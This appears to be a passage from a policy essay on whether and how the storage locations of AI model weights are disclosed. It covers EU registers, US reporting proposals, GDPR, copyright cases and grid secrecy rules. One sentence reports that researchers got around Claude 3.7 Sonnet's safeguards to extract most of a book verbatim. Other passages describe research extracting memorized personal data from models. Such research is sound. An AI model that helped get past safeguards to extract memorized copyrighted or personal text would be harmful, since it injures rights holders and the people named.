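
The Code's audit provisions are too weak to support this argument. Outside security reviews are meant for companies whose "internal expertise is inadequate", and a large developer will probably judge its own security team adequate. Developers share the reviews they commission only as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and they carry out the required data center inspections themselves. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols,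 according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The audits would have started in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law instead requires developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and those assessments need not cover where the weights are stored.

The AI Office could do some of the checking itself, but it is small. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The Office can interview a company's employees, as Fortune (2026) reports, and it runs an anonymous whistleblower channel for insiders, including engineers and contractors. That channel may be more useful than an inspection for detecting a false register, because a technician who knows about an unlisted backup can report that the register is wrong without showing it to anyone.

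Keeping the register secret from the public is easier to defend if someone independent sees it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes the general case that confidential disclosure to a regulator protects trade secrets and still allows real oversight, and European courts already let selected people read sensitive documents under restrictions. For weights, the missing step is publishing the result of such a review. A developer could publish a named, dated statement from a reviewer who had examined 600 randomly chosen machines and found no unlisted copies. This would barely help a thief, and it would tell the public more than a list of addresses could. The Code allows developers to do this but doesn't require it.

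## The 2024 US proposal to report locations to the government

The European register stays with the developer unless an official asks to see it, but in 2024 the US government proposed collecting information itself. Companies would have told the Commerce Department about their largest groups of AI chips, including where they were, and the department would have kept the answers secret. It published the proposal for comment that September but never put it into force.

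### What companies would have reported

The plan began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, would have to report their training plans, who owned and possessed the models' weights, how they protected those weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large enough computing cluster, a group of chips networked closely enough to work on one job, would have to report its existence, location and total computing power.

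The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, then drafted a rule, which the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, published on September 11. A company would have to notify BIS if it was doing either of two things or planned to within six months. One was training a model with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), the figure California later adopted in SB 53. The other was acquiring a cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that speed could do a threshold-sized training run in under two weeks:

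10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs reach only part of the top speed, so several weeks is more realistic.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024. The number would probably be higher now. The hypothetical 100-megawatt data center described earlier, with 57,500 chips, would be just over the computing threshold if each chip could do 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and the 96 sites on Epoch AI's map average about 157 megawatts. But the executive order told Commerce to update the thresholds, so the department could have raised them as clusters grew.

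Companies would have had to send BIS notices four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would have answered each notice with detailed questions, giving the company 30 days to reply. A company with nothing more to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters. BIS estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each of fifteen companies, which is very little for a business installing tens of thousands of chips.

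### Who has the weights, and where they are

The executive order required companies to report the location of computing clusters, but neither the order nor the proposed rule expressly required them to list where they stored model weights. The rule's questions about weights covered "ownership and possession" and the measures protecting them. A developer could answer that it and one cloud company both held the weights, and BIS would still not know which of the cloud company's buildings, of which there might be hundreds, stored them.

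BIS could have asked for more, because its list of topics was a minimum. The law behind the rule, the Defense Production Act of 1950, also lets the president inspect a company's records and premises. Even without asking, officials could sometimes have worked out which site held a model. If a developer reported one cluster and one training run, the checkpoints were probably in that cluster. The copies used to serve users would have been much harder to locate, since eight chips can hold a full copy of a very large model, and a group that small is far below the reporting threshold. The cluster reports would also not have covered archives, which need almost no computing power.

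The proposed rule covered American companies, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. An American company's cluster in the Gulf would therefore have been covered if a branch owned it, but might not have been if the owner was a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary.

The locations in these reports were probably less dangerous than the written accounts of developers' guards, locks and network defenses that BIS also proposed to collect. Outsiders can already find most large AI sites, but not those accounts.

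### The secrecy terms

BIS promised to treat everything companies submitted as confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. That section forbids the government to publish or disclose the information unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the national defense". The Act's definition of national defense is broad and includes homeland security, so a president could probably justify releasing reports after a major theft. But a president could also release one company's reports and not a rival's. People who live near a data center would have no right to the information, however strong their reasons.

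In the proposal, BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Yet the draft had companies send their quarterly notices by email, then provide fuller answers in whatever form BIS prescribed.

Storing sensitive model details securely remained a problem after the proposal. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 Congressional Research Service briefing on a later order, warns that hackers might target such details if they are concentrated in federal systems. In January 2024, an intruder had already broken into a US government system that held chemical plants' security information. As with the European register, BIS could have reduced the risk by reading the details on the company's premises instead of keeping them.

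### Comments and proposals for registries

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, supported the rule and wanted it to go further. Its comment to BIS, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), proposed a national registry of large groups of advanced chips that would list each chip. Chipmakers would report large sales, cloud companies would report what was in their data centers, and BIS could compare the two. Developers would also report which hardware they used to train each model. Later, security features inside the chips could confirm roughly where each one was, making it harder to resell chips secretly. The institute also wanted a confidential channel for employees who thought their company's reports were misleading.

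The chip registry would have resolved the question that the BIS rule left open, at least for training. One list would give the chips' locations, and another would show which chips trained which model. Anyone with both could work out which building had held a model's weights during training. Keeping the lists in separate systems would reduce this risk only until an official needed to compare them.

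*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes registering models instead of chips. Developers would register a model before releasing it and review the entry twice a year. The entry would include general information about the hardware used to develop the model and a description of the security around it. The paper lists the location of hardware among the facts that could be hazardous to publish, because saboteurs or thieves could use them. It compares the registry with the International Atomic Energy Agency's confidential records of nuclear material. Only approved officials could read the entries, but anyone could look up whether a model was registered. Businesses would have to check this before using a powerful model, so customers would help enforce registration without learning any locations.

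The main objection to the BIS rule concerned its legal basis. Critics of Biden's order, many of them Republicans, argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to secure military supplies, and that the government was stretching it to supervise software companies. BIS had anticipated this objection, arguing that arms makers increasingly depend on AI, so officials need to know how many companies can build strong models and whether those models are secure. A government planning for war has an obvious reason to know where the country's computing power is, but the link between military supply and a chatbot's safety tests is weaker.

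The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. The BIS rule, which relied on the order and was still unfinished, went no further. BIS had already collected some answers through a compulsory survey it sent to developers in January 2024, and these presumably remain in its files under the same secrecy terms. A later president could order a similar collection as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

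### Why export control makes the place of weights matter

US law generally treats sending controlled technology to another country as an export, even if the sender transmits it as a file and keeps control of it. Once weights are on the control list, copying them from a server in Virginia to one in Singapore can require a license. The company therefore has to know which country every copy is in, including copies that a cloud provider moves automatically.

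In its last full week, the Biden administration issued a rule that added model weights to the US export control list. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would have required a license to send their weights to many countries. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

Since then the government has concentrated on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers. NVIDIA has announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips, which is close to what Chaudhry proposed two years earlier. Location checks like these show where someone could run a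 powerful model, but not whose weights are on the chips.

Export officials rarely need more than the country and the operator of the site, so reports to them would reveal little that a cloud company's public list of regions doesn't already.

### The secret framework of 2026

The Trump administration's arrangement for examining powerful models is voluntary. In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, the president told security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out compulsory licensing.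 It requires confidentiality and cybersecurity protections for the access but doesn't specify whether officials use the model over a network or receive a copy of the weights, which would then have to be protected in one more place.

Officials finished the framework by the beginning of August and told the companies they would not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies officials hadn't briefed might stay out because they knew too little about it. In June, officials had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main testing unit for AI models, to stop publishing its assessments, according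 to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

The administration's best argument for keeping the test secret is that publishing it would show hackers, and developers hoping to avoid review, what the government looks for. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the test, but told The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works". A White House spokesperson said that even when material is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

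Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1 (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Within two weeks the government sent 132 pages, which revealed the framework "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The nonprofit then narrowed its request to the most important documents, but on October 30 the government refused to release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

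Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the letter and the accompanying list of documents. The government withheld 30 records, totaling 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework, dated July 31, and 28 messages telling AI developers which partners may have early access. Officials said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". They also cited confidential business information, because they had taken the partners' names from the developers' customer lists.

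The companies' other commitments are public but lack detail. On September 29, six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each promised to hire an outside auditor, but the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. As Business Standard describes them, the controls mostly concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems. On December 3, the White House set a December 31 deadline for hiring the auditors, Reuters reported.

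### Oversight when the rules are secret too

The 2024 proposal and the 2026 framework both keep companies' submissions from the public, but they differ in what outsiders can know about the system itself.

| | 2024 proposal | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Compulsory above set thresholds | Voluntary |
| Rules and thresholds | Published for comment | Withheld |
| What companies submit | Secret under section 705 | Secret |
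| Location of large clusters | Required by the executive order | Unknown |

Publishing the rules would have let people outside the government check its work. Someone could have found a cluster above the threshold on Epoch's map and asked a member of Congress to find out whether BIS had received a notice. The answer would have revealed nothing about the weights. An employee could also have recognized a false report, which is difficult if only a few executives have seen the rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that under the present framework, neither the government nor the companies have to say who took part.

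Published rules alone would not have been enough, because BIS could have collected the reports and never read them. It could have shown that it was using them by publishing a few yearly totals, such as how many companies filed, how many filed late and how many sites officials inspected. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly keeps its records of nuclear material confidential but publishes yearly conclusions about whether countries have accounted for their material. With at most fifteen companies filing, the totals would have revealed something about individual companies, but mostly that they were large.

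Courts and Congress can still see more than the public. A judge in a freedom-of-information case can read withheld documents privately, though judges usually defer to officials on national security. In August a group of senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on access to AI models, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised subpoenas. Members who read the classified material could then judge whether the secrecy was justified, but they could tell voters only their conclusion.

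State laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover what federal agencies do with the information they receive. The new auditors might do more to improve the security of weights. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters. These standards could require auditors to check each company's register of weights and publish the result.

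## Personal data in weights and laws that depend on place

The US plan to collect locations was based on national defense, and privacy adds reasons both for and against disclosing where weights are stored. If a model's weights contain personal data, the people concerned may have a right to know where a company stores those weights. But a detailed list of storage sites could expose other people, such as the technicians at a named site, or reveal the business of a customer with its own specially trained model. People often discuss these two problems as one, though a rule that helps with one can make the other worse.

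### How much personal data weights contain

Language models can memorize pieces of their training text and reproduce them. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured this in Pythia, a family of open models whose training text anyone can inspect. They hand-checked 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) from that text. For each one, they gave the model up to 80 tokens that came just before it in the original document, then let the model continue with its most likely next tokens. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, exactly reproduced 66 of the 483 (13.6 percent), and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7 percent. The largest model reproduced almost a fifth of the email addresses but fewer than one in twenty phone numbers.

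Some of that may be guessing, since a model can work out a person's likely email address from a page that names her and her employer, without having seen it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three other models in 32 languages to separate memory from guesswork. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced only about 1 percent of the email addresses. In the successful cases, the prompt already revealed 90 percent of the address on average, by the researchers' measure of overlap. When it revealed less than half, the success rate was close to zero.

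Guessing can't explain every result, though. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sent GPT-J, an older open model, 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header. Over three runs, the replies included an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in the model's training data. The researchers counted only addresses they could find in that data, because models readily invent plausible ones. But the Enron emails have been public for more than twenty years, so the addresses were hardly secret.

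Repetition also affects how well a model memorizes personal data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added invented biographies to the training text of their own models. When a biography appeared 16 times, an 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained most of the others. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the name.

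A general model's weights seem to hold some personal data, mostly about people whose details appear often in the training text. Anyone trying to extract it usually needs to know a good deal already, and a thief who only wanted email addresses could find easier sources than guarded weights. The risk is greater when a company has trained a model further on private records, such as a hospital's letters, because those details aren't on the internet.

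### Whether storing weights means storing personal data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers information relating to an identifiable person. If weights don't contain such information, the GDPR doesn't regulate where a company stores them.

In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that the weights of a large language model don't contain personal data. The paper gives the example of the name "Mia Müller", which a model splits into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The weights record how these fragments tend to follow one another, which the commissioner considered information about language rather than about Mia Müller. The paper contrasts the fragments with vehicle identification numbers and IP addresses, which the EU's highest court has treated as personal data because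 they can lead to a particular person. It concludes that storing a language model on a company's server "is not relevant under data protection law".

On this view, nobody has a privacy right to know where the weights are. People can still demand that a company correct or erase what its chatbot outputs about them, and developers must still follow the law when they train on personal data.

The Hamburg authority knew that researchers had extracted training text from models, but said the law counts only means of identifying someone that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. It argued that these attacks might be unlawful and might take disproportionate effort, since they require expertise and confirming the results requires the original training data. One research team had spent only $200 on its queries, but the authority pointed out that this figure excluded the researchers' time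 and the work of checking the output against nine terabytes of text.

However, someone who extracts an email address can check it by sending an email, without needing nine terabytes of text. The argument from fragments also seems weak, because every computer stores names as numbers, and what matters to Mia Müller is whether anyone can turn those numbers back into information about her. Hamburg is right that no key restores the whole training set from the weights, but one recoverable line could be enough to harm her.

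The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, took a different approach that December after a request from Ireland. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. National authorities are to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the chance of extracting personal data, either directly from the weights or through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data. The company has to support its claim with documents, such as the results of tests against known attacks. A model designed to reveal personal data from its training, such as one trained to mimic a particular person's voice, can't qualify.

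Under the Board's test, whether weights count as anonymous depends partly on how secure they are. Authorities should consider who might get access, including people the developer never meant to have it, and they may treat a public model differently from one that only employees can use. A developer can therefore argue more convincingly that its weights are anonymous if they are hard to steal. After a leak, strangers could attack the weights directly for as long as they liked, without a chatbot's filters in the way, and weights that had passed the test might no longer pass.

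Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) take a stricter view in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, arguing that a model typically falls under data protection law even if it memorizes only a small amount of personal data. The Board's approach fits the experiments better, because the results vary so much with the model, the prompt and how often a person's details appear. But it gives developers less certainty than a general yes or no would.

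Since then, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, has asked the public how to handle memorized data. Its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* defines memorization broadly, including loose reproductions of the training text if they help identify someone. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that data with the names replaced by codes may be personal data for one organization and not for another that can't identify anyone from it. That November the European Commission proposed writing a similar idea into the GDPR, which needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments. Under such a rule, a cloud company that stores encrypted weights without the key could argue more easily that it holds no personal data, even if the developer does.

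### What the GDPR requires companies to disclose about place

If a French developer's weights contain personal data, the GDPR treats copying them to a cloud company's servers in Virginia as a transfer to a "third country", meaning one outside the EU and a few closely associated states.

Article 14 of the GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), applies when a company gets people's data from a source other than those people, as developers do when they collect text from websites. If the developer intends to transfer the data abroad, it must tell them so. It must also tell them whether the European Commission has formally found the other country's privacy protection adequate and, if not, what safeguards apply, such as a contract with standard terms. If contacting people would take disproportionate effort, the developer can put this information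 on its own website instead.

Article 15 lets anyone ask a company whether it is processing data about them. If it is, they can find out who has received the data, especially outside the EU, and what safeguards cover the transfer, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The answer here would probably be the name of a cloud company and "the United States". For weights, the hard part is finding out whether they contain anything about the person at all. A developer can't search weights for a name as it would a customer database. It can only prompt the model and see what comes out, and a correct answer may be a guess, as Luo and colleagues found.

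Article 30 of the GDPR also requires companies to keep a written record of how they use personal data. The record must name any third country the data is sent to and, where possible, describe the company's security measures in general terms. Regulators can demand to see the record, but the public can't. A developer that already keeps a register of its weights, as signatories to the EU's code of practice commit to do, could take the list of countries from that register.

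None of these duties requires a street address, a city or the name of a data center. The only contact details a company must give are those of its own organization and of the people who handle privacy requests. EU regulators advise companies to name the countries, and usually the recipients too, so that people know who has their data. The country matters only if it is outside the EU. Moving the weights from France to Finland, for example, isn't a transfer under these rules, so the developer wouldn't have to tell the public about it.

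The GDPR requires a cloud company that handles personal data for a client to let the client or the client's auditor inspect its arrangements, including on site. The auditor would need to know where the building is, but would normally learn this under a contract that forbids disclosing it.

If the weights contain personal data, the developer would also normally have to notify the privacy regulator within 72 hours of discovering their theft, unless the theft was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and, where possible, roughly how many people it affects, a number that would be very hard to estimate for a model trained on much of the internet. The notice doesn't have to include the weights' location. If the risk to the people affected is high, the developer must notify them too, unless the stolen files were encrypted and the thief has no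 key.

The rules are harder to apply to an American developer. If it collects text from European websites and trains in Virginia, nobody has sent the weights out of the EU, so there may be no transfer of weights to disclose. It may still have to give Europeans the other required information, including who receives their data.

### Whom a detailed list could expose

The people most at risk from a published list of locations are those who work there. They could face threats as well as bribes, and after the shooting at an Indianapolis official's home, companies can't assume that anger about AI will be limited to protests outside data centers. Leaving out names doesn't always protect the staff. Naming a region with 3,000 data center workers singles out nobody, but naming a room that only eight people can enter comes close to naming them, because some of them probably list their job and town online.

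Good security practice forbids researchers from keeping a copy of the weights at home, but a complete register has to include any copy that exists, and the location would be the researcher's house. Publishing only the country may not protect her privacy, because "Belgium, personal laptop" identifies her if she is the company's only employee there. Removing the copy and publishing a worldwide count of copies on personal devices would be safer. The public would also learn more about the company's security from that count than from the country.

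Disclosure exposes customers in a different way. Businesses often pay a developer to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own documents. This produces a separate set of weights or a smaller file of changes to the original. The existence of either can be a secret. A competitor who saw that a drug company had a model for liver disease, or that a bank had one for shipping loans, would learn about that company's plans without reading the training data.

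The training documents may be private, as with the hospital's letters. The Hamburg authority doubts that models store personal data at all, but still advises companies to put as little of it as possible into fine-tuning and to use synthetic data where they can. A list showing which server held the hospital's model would point a thief to the weights most worth searching for private details.

The GDPR makes it hard to publish names. A register that names employees is a file of personal data, and companies must ensure that, by default, such data doesn't become available to an unlimited number of people. A European law could require a register to be published, but it would first have to settle how to handle the names.

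### A register entry, field by field

The entry below is invented. A developer called Larkfield has fine-tuned its main model for an insurer, Osterby Mutual, and runs the fine-tuned version on rented servers. The last column shows what Larkfield could publish.

| Field | Entry in the register | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Larkfield-3, fine-tuned on insurance claims | Larkfield-3 |
| Customer | Osterby Mutual | Withheld |
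| Kind of copy | Answers users; one of six such copies | Counted in a worldwide total |
| Country | Netherlands | Netherlands |
| Cloud region | The cloud company's Dutch region | Named only if the cloud company already lists Larkfield-3 there |
| Building | Site name, street address, hall 4 | Withheld |
| Machine and file path | Server number, account, and a folder called "osterby-claims" | Withheld |
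| Person responsible | An engineer's name and mobile number | A general address for the security team |
| Date loaded | November 3, 2026, 02:14 | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Last check | November 20; the copy was where the register put it | Number of entries checked that quarter, and number of errors |

Removing a field doesn't remove the information if it also appears elsewhere. The folder name identifies the customer, and developers often name folders this way because it helps their own staff. The words "insurance claims" in the model's description also identify the customer if Osterby has told the press that it uses Larkfield. Someone preparing the public version has to check the whole row and then compare it with what is already public.

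Even naming the country can reveal the building if the cloud company has only one AI data center there. Larkfield could then publish "European Union" instead. That would satisfy someone who only wants to know that the weights haven't left the EU, but a Dutch official who wants to know what is stored in the Netherlands would have to ask Larkfield privately.

The date matters less, but the exact time a copy was loaded shows when Larkfield moves weights, which might help an attacker. Giving the quarter is enough to show that the list is current.

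Osterby should see more than the public does. If Larkfield handles the claims data on Osterby's behalf, the GDPR lets the insurer choose whether Larkfield deletes or returns the data when the contract ends. To verify a deletion, Osterby would need to know how many copies of its model existed and when Larkfield destroyed each one, but not which racks held them. A regulator or auditor checking the register would need the full entry, including the building and machine.

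### A lawsuit that depended on where training happened

The country field can also matter in court. In January 2023 the photo licensing company Getty Images sued Stability AI in the High Court in London, alleging that Stability had copied its pictures without permission to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Copyright law is national, so the claim depended on copying in the United Kingdom. According to DLA Piper (2025), Getty argued that Stability had downloaded and stored the pictures on servers or computers there during development and training. Stability tried to have the claim thrown out before trial, arguing that there was no evidence that it had done so.

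Getty gave up the claim during the trial, which began in June 2025. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty admitted it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty also dropped its copyright claim about the pictures that users generated, partly because Stable Diffusion could no longer do what Getty complained of, according to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. A related claim about Getty's database ended with them. The court therefore never decided whether training a model on someone's photographs infringes copyright in the UK.

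For this claim, Getty needed only evidence that the copying had happened in the UK, not an exact address. A register of weights, with a country and date for each training checkpoint, would have been strong evidence of where the main training ran, and might have saved both sides two years of argument. But Getty's complaint was about copying pictures, and the register wouldn't have settled where that happened, because someone could have downloaded them in one country and trained the model in another. Laws that depend on where copying happens also give developers a reason to train where the law is most favourable and to keep the location secret.

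The remaining copyright claim also involved place, because it could apply to weights brought into the UK after training abroad. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* describes it as a claim that Stability had imported, possessed or dealt with an article that it knew, or had reason to believe, was an "infringing copy". Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the judge rejected the claim on November 4, 2025, holding that the weights were not an infringing copy. The judge reasoned that the model doesn't store or reproduce Getty's pictures, which resembles Hamburg's reasoning about names.

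In December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty argues that weights can be an infringing copy even if they contain no copy of a picture. If Getty wins, a developer could infringe UK copyright by bringing weights into the country, wherever it trained the model.

A German court went further than the High Court in GEMA v OpenAI, a case about text brought by a German music rights organization. It found that memorized material in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The paper's experiments show why courts may reach different conclusions about different models. After getting around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers extracted about 96 percent of the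 first Harry Potter book almost word for word, while most of their attempts with other books and models recovered 10 percent or less.

If the German view prevails, every copy of such a model on a server in Germany could count as a copy of the songs or books it has memorized. Publishers would then want to know which countries hold the serving copies, and developers now have little reason to tell them. Knowing the country would be enough to decide where to sue. The exact buildings and machines would matter only if a court ordered the developer to delete the weights, and the developer could identify them to the court in confidence.

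## What the US electric grid keeps secret

Data-protection law mostly requires naming only a country. Rules for the US electric grid need to separate public from secret information more finely, because anyone can see a substation from the road, but few people know which substations the rest of the network can't do without. A substation is a fenced yard of transformers and switches that changes the voltage of electricity and passes it on. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power lines, gas pipelines and many hydroelectric dams, has been deciding what to keep secret for more than twenty years.

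### From withdrawn maps to a protected category

On October 11, 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, FERC removed documents such as detailed maps of energy facilities from its website and public reading room. Staff withdrew whole categories of documents that seemed likely to help an attacker, without reviewing each one. The withdrawal affected tens of thousands of documents, according to FERC's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2003), the rule that replaced this emergency measure.

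Anyone who still wanted one of these records had to request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and 212 requests had arrived by mid-January 2003. FERC wanted to be able to give a dam's drawings to an engineer who needed them and refuse them to a stranger, but under the Act an agency that gives a record to one person must give it to everyone who asks and can't limit what they do with it. The 2003 rule created a category called critical energy infrastructure information and a coordinator who could release it to one person under conditions.

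The American Library Association doubted that withholding documents would stop many attacks, citing an estimate that insiders carry out 70 percent of attacks on infrastructure. Two journalists' groups argued that reporters had used such records to expose dangerous pipelines. FERC replied that it wouldn't rely on the insider estimate when public safety was at risk, and that pipeline safety was the Transportation Department's job. The second reply is weak because FERC's records could help a reporter find an unsafe pipeline even if another agency regulates pipeline safety.

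Companies mostly complained that FERC was withholding too little. In 2001 it had also withheld the locations of existing facilities, but it reversed that decision the following year, and most commenters objected. Some gas companies wanted FERC to set an example by withholding locations, so that the data already in circulation would gradually go out of date. FERC thought this unlikely because of GPS and commercial satellite images, and it concluded that a terrorist could find most energy infrastructure from public sources anyway.

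### The limit on what FERC protects

The rule, *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020), is now section 388.113 of title 18 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It protects "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information" about critical infrastructure if the information meets four conditions. The information must give details about producing or moving energy, be potentially useful to someone planning an attack, be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and not "simply give the general location of the critical infrastructure".

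The word "general" narrows that last condition. FERC's 2002 proposal used only the word "location", which might have left even exact coordinates unprotected. In practice, FERC already protected the precise coordinates of a dam's equipment and the locations of its vulnerable parts.

The 2003 rule's treatment of gas facilities is the closest parallel to the problem of model weights. FERC let the public see maps and drawings of where a site's buildings are, but protected drawings that label particular buildings, such as the control center. A stranger could learn that a site had five buildings without learning which one to attack. A published link between a model and a data center would be the same kind of label.

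FERC also used a middle category, "non-Internet public", for ordinary location maps. Anyone could read them in the reading room, but FERC wouldn't post them online. This made it slow to collect maps of the whole country, and it also made the maps harder to see for residents far from Washington.

The exclusion for general locations doesn't appear in the definition of a second category that Congress created in 2015, critical *electric* infrastructure information. This category includes everything in the older one, plus any other information about critical parts of the high-voltage grid that FERC or the Secretary of Energy designates. Officials could therefore try to designate a substation's location, and state and local agencies would then have to withhold it too. A law on model weights meant to keep data center locations public would need to include the exclusion in every definition.

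### How an outsider gets protected material

Someone who isn't taking part in a FERC case sends the coordinator a signed request for the material. The request must explain what they need it for, why nothing else will do, and how long they will need it. The coordinator can also ask for their date and place of birth. The company that supplied the material normally gets at least five business days to comment, and the coordinator then weighs the person's need against how sensitive the material is.

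Successful applicants sign a nondisclosure agreement. They promise to use the material only for the stated purpose, discuss it only with other authorized people, keep it secure, return or destroy it on request, and report any leak. FERC may audit them. Applicants who are refused can appeal to FERC's general counsel and then go to court. A landowner near a project can get detailed maps of its route by proving ownership, without signing an NDA.

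These agreements let outsiders see information, unlike the NDAs that data center developers signed with local governments, which kept information from residents. Someone living beside a server hall could similarly have a right to see the fire plan or the noise study, regardless of any NDA, without having a right to know whose model runs inside.

A designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it. Even after it lapses, the material stays secret until the coordinator decides otherwise.

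In *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026), six regional grid operators and eight utilities asked FERC to tighten its protections for this information. New York's operator alone has recently handled between 1,421 and 2,461 requests a year, mainly related to proposals to connect new projects to the grid. The petitioners expect data centers to increase the number of requests. They want recipients to certify that their security measures are in place, because an NDA doesn't protect the information from hackers. In 2022, hackers breached the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy and obtained transmission data and model files from several utilities' projects.

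The petitioners also worry that AI could combine many harmless-looking releases into something dangerous. But they concede that excessive secrecy would delay construction and research, and they see no need to change FERC's definition. Many companies fought to keep locations secret in 2003, but the petitioning companies no longer ask for that.

### Metcalf and the nine substations

In April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and knocked out 17 transformers. Operators avoided a local blackout by rerouting power, and police had arrested no one by the following March, according to NPR's *Small-Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid, Report Says* (2014).

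FERC had started studying this danger shortly before the shooting. Early in 2013 its chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, told staff to identify the most critical substations by location and simulate their failure. In February 2014, after leaving the agency, Wellinghoff described the Metcalf attack in press interviews. Four senators began asking questions, and on March 7 FERC ordered a physical-security standard, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman.

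On March 12 the Wall Street Journal reported the study's finding that losing nine of the country's 55,000 substations could cause a national blackout lasting weeks or months. FERC considered thirty substations critical, and the Journal said it wasn't publishing the list, according to KTOO's *Small-Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid* (2014). Cheryl LaFleur, FERC's acting head, still condemned the article, according to Courthouse News' *FERC Blasts WSJ for Reporting Blackout Risk*.

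The article can't have prompted the standard, because FERC had ordered it five days earlier. The February interviews probably did, at least in part. Inside Energy & Environment's *FERC Acknowledges Physical Security Risks to Bulk Power System* (2014) notes that the media first drew public attention to the danger. Describing one real attack and the weak protection at such sites seems to have been enough to get action, without disclosing the number or names of critical substations.

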